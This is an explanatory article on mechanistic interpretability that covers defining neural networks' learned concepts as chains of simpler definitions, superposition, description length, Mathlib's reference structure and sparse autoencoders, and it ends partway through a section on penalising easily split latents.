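# Breaking neural networks' learned concepts into chains of simpler definitions

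## What it means to define a neural network's concept step by step

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Its designers arrange it in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. An automatic training procedure then adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. Nobody writes a definition of a wheel or a verb into the program, yet researchers who look inside a trained network often find a quantity that rises when a picture contains a wheel and stays near zero otherwise. The network has learned a concept, which may not match the human one.

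Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these quantities and the calculations between them. One way to explain such a quantity is to define it in steps, as a geometry textbook defines a square using sides and right angles, and angles using lines and points. A *definition chain* for a learned concept is an ordered series of definitions, each of which uses only earlier definitions and a fixed starting vocabulary, the *base terms*. Base terms may be everyday words, concepts that people have labelled in a set of images, raw input values such as the brightness of a pixel, or the primitive commands of a programming language. The chain's *depth* is the number of definitions on the longest path from the concept down to base terms.

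In a set of slides titled *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared an unexplained network to code in which every variable has a name but no definition: `is_line = ???`, `is_wheel = ???`, `is_car = ???`. In a real network, the variables don't have names either. A definition chain replaces each `???` with a definition that uses only variables already defined.

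### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's *activation*. A list of two numbers describes an arrow on a sheet of paper. A list of a thousand numbers likewise describes an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space, where lengths and angles work as they do on paper.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in this space. If "wheel" has one direction and "window" another, a picture with both produces an activation that is roughly the sum of the two directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In symbols, features with strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, … give the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside language software, are a familiar example. Subtracting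 the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". Only the last step, writing features into the activation, is plain addition. Detecting a wheel from pixels takes the network several layers of more complicated arithmetic.

A feature is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include pointless mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, may have discovered about chemistry that chemists do not know. Elhage and colleagues settled for the third, which defines a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, though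 they admitted that this is slightly circular. Three years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, still found no satisfactory formal definition. For most purposes, it is enough to define a *learned concept* loosely as a feature, or a stable combination of features, that the network uses in its computation.

A layer with two neurons can hold more than two features, and this *superposition* causes much of the trouble in the field. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with a tiny network that receives five numbers x, one per feature, compresses them into two numbers h = Wx, and reconstructs the five as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The ReLU step replaces every negative number with zero, and b is an adjustable constant for each feature. They varied how often each feature was absent. When all five were usually present, the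 network represented the two most important features in one dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of arrows, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The geometry shows why this works and when it fails. In a regular pentagon of arrows with length one, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. When a single feature is on at full strength, the reading along either neighbour's arrow is 0.31, even though the neighbour is absent, and the reading along either of the two far arrows is −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the small positive readings, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. But when two features whose arrows are not neighbours are both on at full strength, their sum points along the arrow between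 them with length 0.62, so no decoder can distinguish this input from the middle feature alone at strength 0.62. The network gets such cases wrong. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, however, two or more of the five occur together on only about 8% of inputs, so the errors are rare enough to be worth accepting.

Two dimensions can hold more than five features. The post *Alternative Models of Superposition* describes a training objective that scores only the features that are present, which lets dozens fit into two dimensions, though the researchers spent about 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in it. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for many more features. It is less certain that large networks work this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results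 apply to large networks, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is true or merely a useful assumption.

Single neurons may make poor units for a definition, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They found no subtle property that the three share. Such neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight has to represent 25 different links.

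### A car out of windows and wheels

*Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, remains the clearest place to see a definition chain inside a network, though both the paper and the classifier are old by the field's standards. Its central notion is the *circuit*, a subset of a network's parts and connections that together compute something. Olah and colleagues read circuits directly from the weights. Each neuron in InceptionV1 multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. A positive weight means the earlier feature counts as evidence for the later one, and a negative weight means it counts as evidence against it. Because the network handles images, the weights also depend on position, so a feature may count as evidence for the later one at the top of a small window on the image and against it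 at the bottom.

Olah and colleagues found a car-detecting neuron in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a set of reading notes on their article, lists the car body as a third ingredient. So the network's definition of a car is something like "a car body with windows above and wheels below".

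The ingredients have definitions of their own. Lower down, the network assembles circle detectors from curve detectors, and curve detectors from line detectors and cruder curve detectors. The curve step is the one that Olah and colleagues describe in most detail. The weights between a crude curve detector and a full one form a five-by-five grid, and the positive weights in that grid lie along an arc. At each point of the arc, the full detector gains from a short curve that runs in the same direction and loses from one that runs the opposite way. Written out as a chain with "line" as its base term, the whole thing might read:

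1. A *curve* is a row of lines and short curves, each touching the same arc.
2. A *circle* is a set of curves in all orientations around one centre.
3. A *wheel* is a circle with the right filling and surroundings.
4. A *car* is a car body with windows above and wheels below.

The depth is four. The step from circles to wheels is only a plausible guess, which someone would have to check against the weights.

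Other steps in the same network combine concepts using different logic. InceptionV1 recognises dog heads through two mirrored pathways that span several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. That neuron's definition therefore contains an "or", whereas the definition of the car is closer to an "and" that also specifies where the parts are.

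### What the vector contains, what computes it, what sets it off

In the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads its clean car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so no neuron there is purely for cars. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so a later layer can still tell them apart. The pentagon also works because its features rarely occur together.

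This detail helps separate three questions that people often confuse when they ask what a concept is made of. The first, composition, is which neurons add up to the concept's vector. For "car" in this later layer, they are largely dog neurons. The second, computation, is which earlier features the network uses to compute the concept. It uses the car detector in mixed4c, which is in turn computed from windows and wheels. The third, response, is which inputs activate the concept, and the answer is pictures of cars. All three answers are correct, but a reader who took the list of neurons for a definition would wrongly conclude that InceptionV1 represents cars as a kind of dog.

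It is easier to mistake a vector's parts for a definition of its concept when the parts sound sensible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and split the dictionary's own entries into parts. One entry, from the language model GPT-2, stood for Einstein, and its vector split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These parts describe what the vector is made of, not how GPT-2 comes to activate the entry. The letters of the name may well be enough to activate it, without GPT-2 first computing that anyone is a scientist. The three parts also don't specify when the entry activates, because they fit Max Planck equally well. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) seeks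 dictionary entries that resist this kind of splitting, but concedes that Einstein may still deserve an entry of its own.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that dictionary methods, currently the most popular way to decompose activations, split up a mechanism's inputs and outputs but don't describe the mechanism itself. Finding out how one set of features produces the next takes further work.

Looking at responses has its own weakness, because the answer depends on which inputs someone tries. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction and said what the direction meant. Their answers changed dramatically depending on the data set the texts came from.

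Because these questions are separate, a feature can be indivisible and still have a step-by-step definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units that do not break down into simpler independent factors. This condition concerns a feature's composition, so a curve detector can be indivisible within its own layer even if the network computes it from lines in the previous layer.

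### When a chain counts as an explanation

Not every list of definitions explains something. A chain has to be faithful, locally simple, and anchored in terms that people already understand.

*Faithfulness* is how closely a definition matches what the network computes. Researchers test it by prediction, checking whether the definition predicts when the feature will respond, and by intervention, checking whether changing an ingredient changes the feature as the definition implies. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors extensively in both ways. They drew artificial curves and checked that the neurons responded near the expected orientation, and not to straight lines or sharp corners. They also rotated pictures and saw one detector's response weaken as the next one's grew. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation, and it behaved much like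 the original. For the car detector, they interpreted the weights but didn't build a replacement in the article, so that definition has weaker support.

A step is *locally simple* if it is short and understandable to someone who knows the earlier steps. A chain of locally simple steps can still contain thousands of definitions. Its description length, meaning its total length in bits, is a separate measure.

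Anchoring requires the chain to end in base terms its readers know. Otherwise, a reader can follow every step without knowing what the definitions are about.

A chain can satisfy any two of these and fail on the remaining one:

- **Faithful and anchored, but not simple.** Every neuron already has a perfectly accurate definition in terms of pixel values, namely the full arithmetic that leads up to it. Nobody can read it.
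- **Faithful and simple, but not anchored.** Suppose direction 4,071 responds whenever directions 212 and 88 do, and those two have equally tidy definitions through other numbered directions, all the way down to a set that nobody recognises. Someone could predict the network's behaviour with such a chain without learning what the concept is.
- **Simple and anchored, but not faithful.** "A fish has fins, scales and a tail" is short and familiar. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers who hold them up for the camera.

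The last failure is probably the most dangerous, because the definition looks right. Sharkey and colleagues complain that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and that researchers have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

The demands also conflict. Besides its neat arc of weights, the curve detector has many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they do not understand. Leaving these out makes the definition slightly wrong, but an exact definition that includes them is no longer simple. Anyone designing a method for building chains has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a step that fits in a sentence.

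### Concepts that nobody has named

The main reason to define a network's concepts step by step is that nobody can understand a network by trying out inputs, because the number of possible images or texts grows exponentially with their size. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah points out that programmers who reverse engineer software have the same problem and solve it by reading the code, which is finite. A network's weights are also finite and could be read in a similar way, if someone can divide its activations into variables and find out what each one means. Olah doesn't expect the explanation to be short, since a large network should be at least as hard to decipher as a large program. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, adds practical reasons. For instance, the law requires mortgage assessment decisions to be explainable,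 which rules out opaque models.

A concept like "car" arguably doesn't need a chain, since the single word gets most of the meaning across. Chains are more useful for concepts that have no word, which networks may have because they often solve problems in ways that people do not. Sharkey and colleagues point to a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers through waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. People cannot predict a protein's structure from its sequence at all, so whatever concepts a successful network uses for that task may be new to everyone. Bereska and Gavves add that image changes too small for people to see can make classifiers fail, which some researchers take as a sign that networks rely on patterns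 no human perceives. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* calls such things "alien concepts".

A definition can help people understand a concept that has no everyday name. For example, the early layers of InceptionV1 contain a family of neurons that at first puzzled Olah and colleagues. These neurons respond to fine, busy texture on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other. Nobody had predicted this concept, but it can be defined in one sentence of ordinary vocabulary. Its use is also easy to see once someone points it out, because such a contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues named the neurons high-low frequency detectors. A concept from protein chemistry may not be as easy to define, since this one is computed only a few steps from the pixels.

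Unnamed concepts also affect where the search has to begin. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start from a list of human concepts and look for parts of the network that match, so they cannot find concepts missing from the list. In reverse engineering, they start by decomposing the network into parts, then describe what each part does and validate the descriptions, going back to an earlier step whenever a test fails. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the describing step with a toy program of four assignments. "Blue" is a function of the input, "purple" a function of blue, "green" a function of blue and purple, and "red" a function of green. These assignments form a definition chain of depth four, which they treat as a hypothesis until somebody has used it to predict what the network will do.

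## How a chain of definitions shortens a description

In Sharkey and colleagues' toy program, the definition of "green" can mention "blue" and "purple" by name instead of repeating how to compute them. With four variables, this saves a line or two. In longer chains, a definition that repeated every computation could be too long for anyone to write down.

### Counting bits

The *description length* of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, treats the language as a decompression program U, which turns a short string of bits y into the thing x that y describes. The description length of x is the length of the shortest y that works:

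C_U(x) = min { |y| : U(y) = x }.

The length of the shortest description depends on the language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount. Shen's argument uses the same method as self-extracting archives. If a friend's computer lacks the right decompression program, the sender can put that program in front of the compressed file. Every description then grows by the length of the program, however large the described thing is. This added length hardly matters for a library of a million definitions, but it could exceed the definition of a single concept such as "wheel", so the choice of base terms matters a good deal in practice. Shen also proves that no program can compute the shortest description in general, so practical work measures the shortest one found so far, which is only an upper limit on the true minimum.

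A chain also needs the length of x for a reader who already knows y, written C(x | y). For definitions d₁ to d_k, where the last one defines the concept,

C(d_k) ≤ C(d₁) + C(d₂ | d₁) + … + C(d_k | d₁, …, d_{k−1}) + overhead.

This holds because a reader given the shortest description of each step, one after another, can decode d₁, use it to decode d₂, and so on until they reach the concept.

The overhead comes from marking where one step ends and the next begins. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives an example in which the letters A, B, C and D have the codes 10, 110, 1 and 0, so the message 110 could mean B, CA or CCD. Shen puts the length of a description in front of it, in binary with every digit doubled, followed by 01. Doubled digits only produce the pairs 00 and 11, so 01 marks the end of the number. A step of 100 bits needs 16 extra bits, and a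 step of 1,000 bits needs 22. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), in *Algorithmic Statistics*, cite a stricter result in which the overhead for a pair shrinks to a constant, provided that every description marks its own end and the second may use the shortest program for the first.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a bad chain can be far longer than necessary. For example, a chain that defines a wheel could include an irrelevant telephone directory and still satisfy the inequality. A chain also cannot be shorter than the shortest description in a full programming language, because that description may already contain its own definitions. The saving is relative to a language without names, such as a flat list of cases.

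### Ten switches

Computer scientists call the concept "an odd number of switches are on" parity. For ten switches, a flat definition of parity is a list of clauses joined by "or", such as "switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off and switch 3 is off…". Every clause must mention all ten switches, because flipping an omitted switch would turn an odd count into an even one while the clause still applied. Each clause therefore covers exactly one combination. Half of the 1,024 combinations have an odd count, so the definition needs 512 clauses of ten parts each.

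A chain needs nine short steps. The first defines p₂ as true when exactly one of switches 1 and 2 is on. The second defines p₃ as true when either p₂ is true or switch 3 is on, but not both. The remaining steps add one switch at a time in the same way, up to p₁₀, which is the concept.

The list of cases takes 5,120 bits, one for each on or off. A table with the answer for every combination takes 1,024 bits, and the chain takes 90. Each of the chain's nine steps names two ingredients from at most 18 candidates (ten switches and eight earlier definitions), so each name takes five bits and each step takes ten. All steps have the same length, so no extra bits are needed to mark where one ends. The gap widens quickly as switches are added. With 20 switches, the list has 524,288 clauses of 20 parts each, and the chain has 19 steps.

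This count assumes that the reader already knows "exactly one of". If the base terms include only "and", "or" and "not", each step becomes "a and not b, or b and not a", which mentions each of its two ingredients twice. The nine steps then contain 36 mentions instead of 18, still far fewer than in the list.

### Writing the chain out in full

In the version with "and", "or" and "not", the definition of p₃ uses p₂ twice, the definition of p₄ uses p₃ twice, and so on. Replacing each name with its definition therefore roughly doubles the length at every step. Written out in terms of switches alone, the definition of p₂ contains 4 mentions of switches, p₃ contains 10, p₄ contains 22, and p₁₀ contains 1,534.

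The arrangement of the steps also affects the depth and the length of the written-out version. Someone could instead split the switches into two groups of five, split those again, and combine the results pair by pair. That still takes nine steps, but the depth falls from nine to four, and the written-out version has only 112 mentions.

A chain of definitions shortens a description by using definitions more than once. In the simplest case, each definition consists of two copies of the previous one. Each is only two items long, but its expanded length doubles at every level, reaching 1,024 base terms at depth 10 and more than a billion at depth 30. The base-2 logarithm of the expanded length therefore grows by one bit per level. If each definition instead used the previous one once and added one new term, the expanded length would grow by only one term per level, and the names would save almost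 nothing.

Definitions can shorten a description enormously and still not be worth having. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes a deliberately silly procedure that takes a few statements, joins every pair with "and", then does the same with the results. The statements double in length each round. Starting from ten statements, five rounds produce roughly 10³². All of these have short chains of definitions, but none is worth reading.

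### Measurements on a library of mathematics

The largest measurements of such chains come from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics written in the programming language Lean. Each entry, such as a definition or theorem, refers to earlier entries by name. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) counted how often each of the about 464,000 entries in an October 2025 version refers to each of the others.

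They then compared two lengths. The *wrapped length* of an entry is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in its text as written. The *unwrapped length* is the number of primitive terms that would remain if every name were replaced with its contents, repeatedly, down to Lean's core. A computer can calculate the unwrapped length without writing out the expansion, by adding up the unwrapped lengths of the entry's references and counting each as often as it occurs.

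Wrapped length hardly changes with depth, and its median stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens from the bottom of the library to a depth of about 300. Unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level, as in the pure case above. The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms, which is roughly consistent with the 10⁹⁰ that three hundred doublings would give. Some very short entries also have enormous expansions. One entry of seven tokens unwraps to 10⁴⁸ terms, but most of that compression comes from the deep definition it refers to.

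These numbers should be applied to definitions with care, because they also cover theorems. About 79% of the entries in Mathlib are theorems (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *The Network Structure of Mathlib*), and a theorem's unwrapped length includes its proof. When Aksenov and colleagues kept only the names of definition-like entries, they found little compression, so most of the shortening seems to depend on reusing proved results. Theorem names and definitions shorten a description in the same way, but a reader can often understand what a theorem states without unpacking its proof.

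Some of the unwrapped length probably reflects the compiler's bookkeeping rather than mathematics. Li and colleagues found that the compiler inserts 74.2% of all references automatically, for instance to work out which kind of addition a plus sign means. Aksenov and colleagues counted wrapped length in the source text but took references from Lean's internal version, which includes the compiler's additions.

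Li and colleagues also analysed definitions separately, in a version from February 2026. Lean stores a *definitional height* for each ordinary definition, which counts the layers its checker may have to unfold. Raising a number to a power is repeated multiplication, and multiplication is repeated addition, so the power operation has height three. Across 53,962 ordinary definitions, the median height is 7, the mean is 10.1 and the maximum is 60, and 90% of the heights are below 23. The ten highest definitions all belong to measure theory, the branch of mathematics behind integrals and probability. Chains made only of definitions are therefore much shallower than chains that include proofs, which have 300 levels.

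Another 42,786 definitions are abbreviations, which Lean always unfolds, and 4,273 are marked so that Lean never unfolds them. For the checker, a marked definition works much like a base term, because later steps can use its name but not its contents. A reader can similarly stop unfolding definitions once the remaining terms are clear.

Even depth is not fully objective. Li and colleagues report 84 layers for the whole network of references, while Aksenov and colleagues found about 300. The teams extracted their networks differently and ended up with different numbers of entries, which probably explains most of the gap.

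### When a few names are enough

Aksenov and colleagues studied two artificial languages to explain Mathlib's pattern. In one, the order of symbols doesn't matter, as on a shopping list where only the quantities count. In the other, any change of order produces a different expression.

The simplest order-free language has a single symbol, a tally mark, and writes the number 999,999 as 999,999 marks. Adding names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 shortens this to nine copies of each name and nine single marks, 54 symbols in all. Each new name has a short definition, ten copies of the previous one, and allows the language to write numbers ten times as large with nine more symbols. This is ordinary place notation, and it matches the main pattern in Mathlib, where steps stay equally short while expanded length grows exponentially with depth.

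More names would shorten the expressions further. Every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so with a name for each of the thousand squares up to a million, any number up to a million takes at most four symbols. But someone would have to remember a thousand names. More names also make searching harder. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that every added abstraction increases the number of options at each step of a search for a proof. Finding a good set of names automatically is a separate problem.

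In the fully ordered language, names help much less. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 letters over the alphabet a and b. With a vocabulary of about a million (2²⁰) symbols, a text of s symbols can express at most 2²⁰ˢ different strings, so some of the 1,000-letter strings need at least 50 symbols. A million names therefore shorten the worst cases by a factor of at most 20, whereas five names shortened 999,999 tally marks by a factor of more than 18,000. Aksenov and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of names of each length grows only as a fixed power of that length, the gain never exceeds a constant factor. A larger gain requires exponentially many names.

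They argue that the gain from adding names depends on how fast the number of different expressions grows with length, and not strictly on order itself. In the order-free language, that number grows like a power of the length, while in the fully ordered one it multiplies with every added letter. They also describe systems where order matters to a limited extent, but the number of expressions still grows slowly and a few names give an exponential gain.

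The match with Mathlib is suggestive, but the measurements can't test the role of order directly, because the network of references is the same for two proofs that use the same lemmas equally often in different orders. The depth of the hierarchy is better evidence. In the fully ordered language with a moderate vocabulary, named strings would almost never contain other named strings, so chains would stop at depth one, but Mathlib's chains are far deeper. Still, Aksenov and colleagues could not identify which Mathlib entries play the role of 10, 100 and 1,000, and they call this an open problem.

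Chains of definitions therefore help only where a domain has structure that the definitions can name. Much of what is provable, even in mathematics, probably lacks such structure. For example, when no assignment of true and false satisfies a large logical formula with no special pattern, researchers believe that the shortest proof of this is typically little more than a check of every assignment, which no definitions could shorten. Such structure is also rare among yes-or-no concepts over the ten switches, since there are 2¹⁰²⁴ of them and 90-bit descriptions can define at most 2⁹⁰.

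Naming repeated blocks is a weaker way to shorten a description than writing a program, so a concept could have a short program but no short chain of plain substitutions. For example, a short program prints the digits of π, but nobody knows how to shorten the digits by naming blocks that repeat.

### What a network would have to show

The Mathlib evidence concerns mathematics that people selected and organised for others to use. When a proof or definition gets too long, contributors can split it, which may be one reason wrapped length stays flat. Ordinary training rewards a network for correct outputs but doesn't similarly reward it for keeping its steps short. The car detector in InceptionV1 has a four-step chain, but one example picked for its clarity can't establish a trend.

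A large unwrapped length would prove nothing about a network, because even a network with random weights can have one. If every neuron takes input from all 1,000 neurons in the layer before it, the arithmetic for one neuron expands to 10³⁰ terms after ten layers. Each step in that arithmetic has 1,000 terms, so the steps are far from locally simple. The relevant evidence would be steps that stay short as depth increases.

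To show that chains shorten descriptions of learned concepts, researchers would need definition chains for a large, unselected sample of concepts from early and late layers, all written in one language with the same base terms. They could then plot the length of each step against its depth and count how many later definitions reuse it. They would also need to compare each chain's total length, including every supporting definition, with the shortest equally faithful flat definition they can find. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights would show how much of the apparent compression comes from the method itself. A positive result would concern only length, since a very short chain may use notation that nobody can read.

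Errors can build up along a chain, so researchers need to measure faithfulness separately at every depth. In Lean, every proof is checked and replacing a name with its definition doesn't change the meaning, but definitions of a network's concepts are usually approximate. If each of the nine parity steps were right 99% of the time, with independent errors, the final answer would be right only about 92% of the time.

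## Splitting a concept into parts within one layer

To define a learned concept, researchers must first separate it from everything else the same layer represents at the same time. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions called *latents*. Ideally, each latent would match one feature, and complicated features would be sums of simpler ones. In practice, the training method often pushes latents towards combining several features.

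### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE receives an activation x, such as the 768 numbers that one layer of the small GPT-2 model produces for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Leask and colleagues write its two steps as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder. For each latent, it multiplies the activation x by a row of weights, adds a constant, and applies σ, which turns most of the results into zeros and leaves the rest positive. A latent is active if its result is positive. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction in activation space. The decoder scales each active latent's direction by that latent's result, then adds up the scaled directions and a constant to get x̂, an approximate copy of x.

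The encoder therefore determines when a latent switches on, and the decoder determines what it contributes, but the two need not have the same meaning.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)).

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the copy. S grows with the number or the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets the weight of S. Many autoencoders add a small term that revives latents that have stopped activating. Others drop S and keep only the k strongest latents for each token.

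Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one GPT-2 layer, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. On average, about 35 to 44 latents are active per token. The reconstruction error falls with each doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest. Larger dictionaries therefore reconstruct the layer's activations more accurately, but their latents aren't necessarily better parts to split a concept into.

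### Why sparsity favours blue squares

Suppose a network sees pictures that each show one circle, square or triangle, coloured red, green or blue. One dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. Another could have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one.

Both dictionaries can copy the activation perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity term, S. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length one, their sum has length 1.41. The six-latent dictionary represents this sum with two latents of strength 1, for a total of 2, while the nine-latent dictionary uses one compound latent of strength 1.41. The nine-latent dictionary therefore has the lower sparsity penalty, whether S counts active latents or adds up their strengths.

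The six latents would be the better result for someone writing definitions, because "blue square" can then be defined simply as "blue and square". With the nine, "blue square" is a basic term, and "blue" becomes "blue circle or blue square or blue triangle". The compound dictionary also grows faster. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 compound latents, but only 20 separate ones.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

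Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging an SAE by description length. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to name the latent and give its strength. If L₀ latents out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits.

Greater sparsity lowers L₀ but usually needs a larger D, which makes each name longer. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text has only one active entry, but its name alone takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, but this seems to be a mistake, because it multiplies 7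 by 1,999 where their formula adds them. The corrected total of 2,006 bits is still more than the autoencoder's 1,405. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because its copy captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing.

Description length can also show when a compound latent is worthwhile. An on/off signal that is on with probability p takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits to encode. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently. Separate latents for A and B give an average of 0.20 active latents per input, while latents for "only A", "only B" and "both" give 0.19, so the three latents have a lower sparsity penalty. But the three take 0.954 bits to encode and the two take 0.938, so the two have the shorter description. If A and B were still each present 10% of the time but occurred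 together on 8% of inputs, the three would take only 0.685 bits and the two would still take 0.938, so a separate latent for "both" would be worthwhile.

The colours and shapes are a harder case for this argument. Each of the six separate latents is on for a third of the pictures, so their signals take 6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 bits per picture. The nine compound latents take 9 × H(1/9) = 4.53 bits. Both sets of signals include information the friend could work out, for instance that a red shape isn't blue, but the compound dictionary needs fewer bits because its signals include less of it. A code without this redundancy needs log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits with either dictionary.

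The dictionary also adds to the description length. At 7 bits per number, each GPT-2 direction takes 5,376 bits, so the three extra latents take 16,128. With the wasteful code, the compound dictionary saves enough bits to make up for this after about 16,400 pictures, but with the better code it never does. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of most of their calculations because its size stays fixed as the data grows. Description length is still a better guide than sparsity, but minimizing it won't always give the parts a person would choose.

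It did so in their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels but the same error. Small dictionaries with many active latents contained dots and fragments. Large dictionaries with few active latents contained almost complete digits, close to copies of the training images. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. They judged by eye that strokes are the meaningful parts, though few people would disagree.

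### An autoencoder for an autoencoder

If large dictionaries contain "blue squares", a second autoencoder might be able to split them into parts. Leask and colleagues trained one, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. Its dictionary has only 2,304 entries, too few to store each direction separately, so it had to learn parts that many directions share. It uses about four parts per direction.

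The "Einstein" latent has parts for astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E, as well as its scientific, German and famous parts. The "Rugby" latent splits into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. The latent for the Android operating system splits into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Some of these parts name a category and some describe spelling. Others, such as Californian cities for Android, only reflect what the concept tends to appear with and wouldn't belong in a dictionary definition.

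To check the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It succeeded for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. So the parts are related to the latent, but picking a latent out of five is much easier than defining it.

By the formula above, describing a direction with four parts and 7-bit strengths takes about 73 bits, compared with 5,376 for the full direction. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance among the directions, so these short descriptions leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

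### Dictionaries of different sizes

The parts that the meta-SAE found closely resemble the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. This suggests that a large dictionary partly consists of combinations of entries from a small one. Leask and colleagues tested the extent to which this is true by *stitching*, which means moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measuring the error.

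Some latents improve the copy when added to the smaller dictionary, so it must have lacked their information. Others make the copy worse because the smaller dictionary already has similar latents, so the same content is added twice. Replacing those similar latents with the new ones avoids the problem. The similarity of the latents' directions predicts fairly well which case applies. For GPT-2, Leask and colleagues set the dividing line at a cosine of 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

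Of the 1,536 latents in the larger autoencoder, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with the 768 latents in the smaller one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latent in the smaller autoencoder has a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding the 657 latents to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10%.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be split further. Their small dictionaries are incomplete, and their large ones contain latents that split. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give canonical units, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and none of the largest autoencoders, so a canonical dictionary could still exist. But just enlarging the dictionary seems a poor way to look for one,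 since the pressure that produced "blue square" remains.

### Penalising latents that are easy to split

Levinson changed the pressure itself by training the main autoencoder and the meta-SAE together. If Wᵢ is the direction of latent i and Ŵᵢ is the meta-SAE's copy of it, the latent receives the penalty

pᵢ = exp(−‖Wᵢ − Ŵᵢ‖² / s),

where s sets how close a copy must be to count as good. The penalty is near 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild from a few parts and near 0 for one that it cannot. The main autoencoder's loss includes the average penalty, so training pushes its directions away from anything easy to rebuild. The meta-SAE then adapts to the new directions, and the cycle continues.

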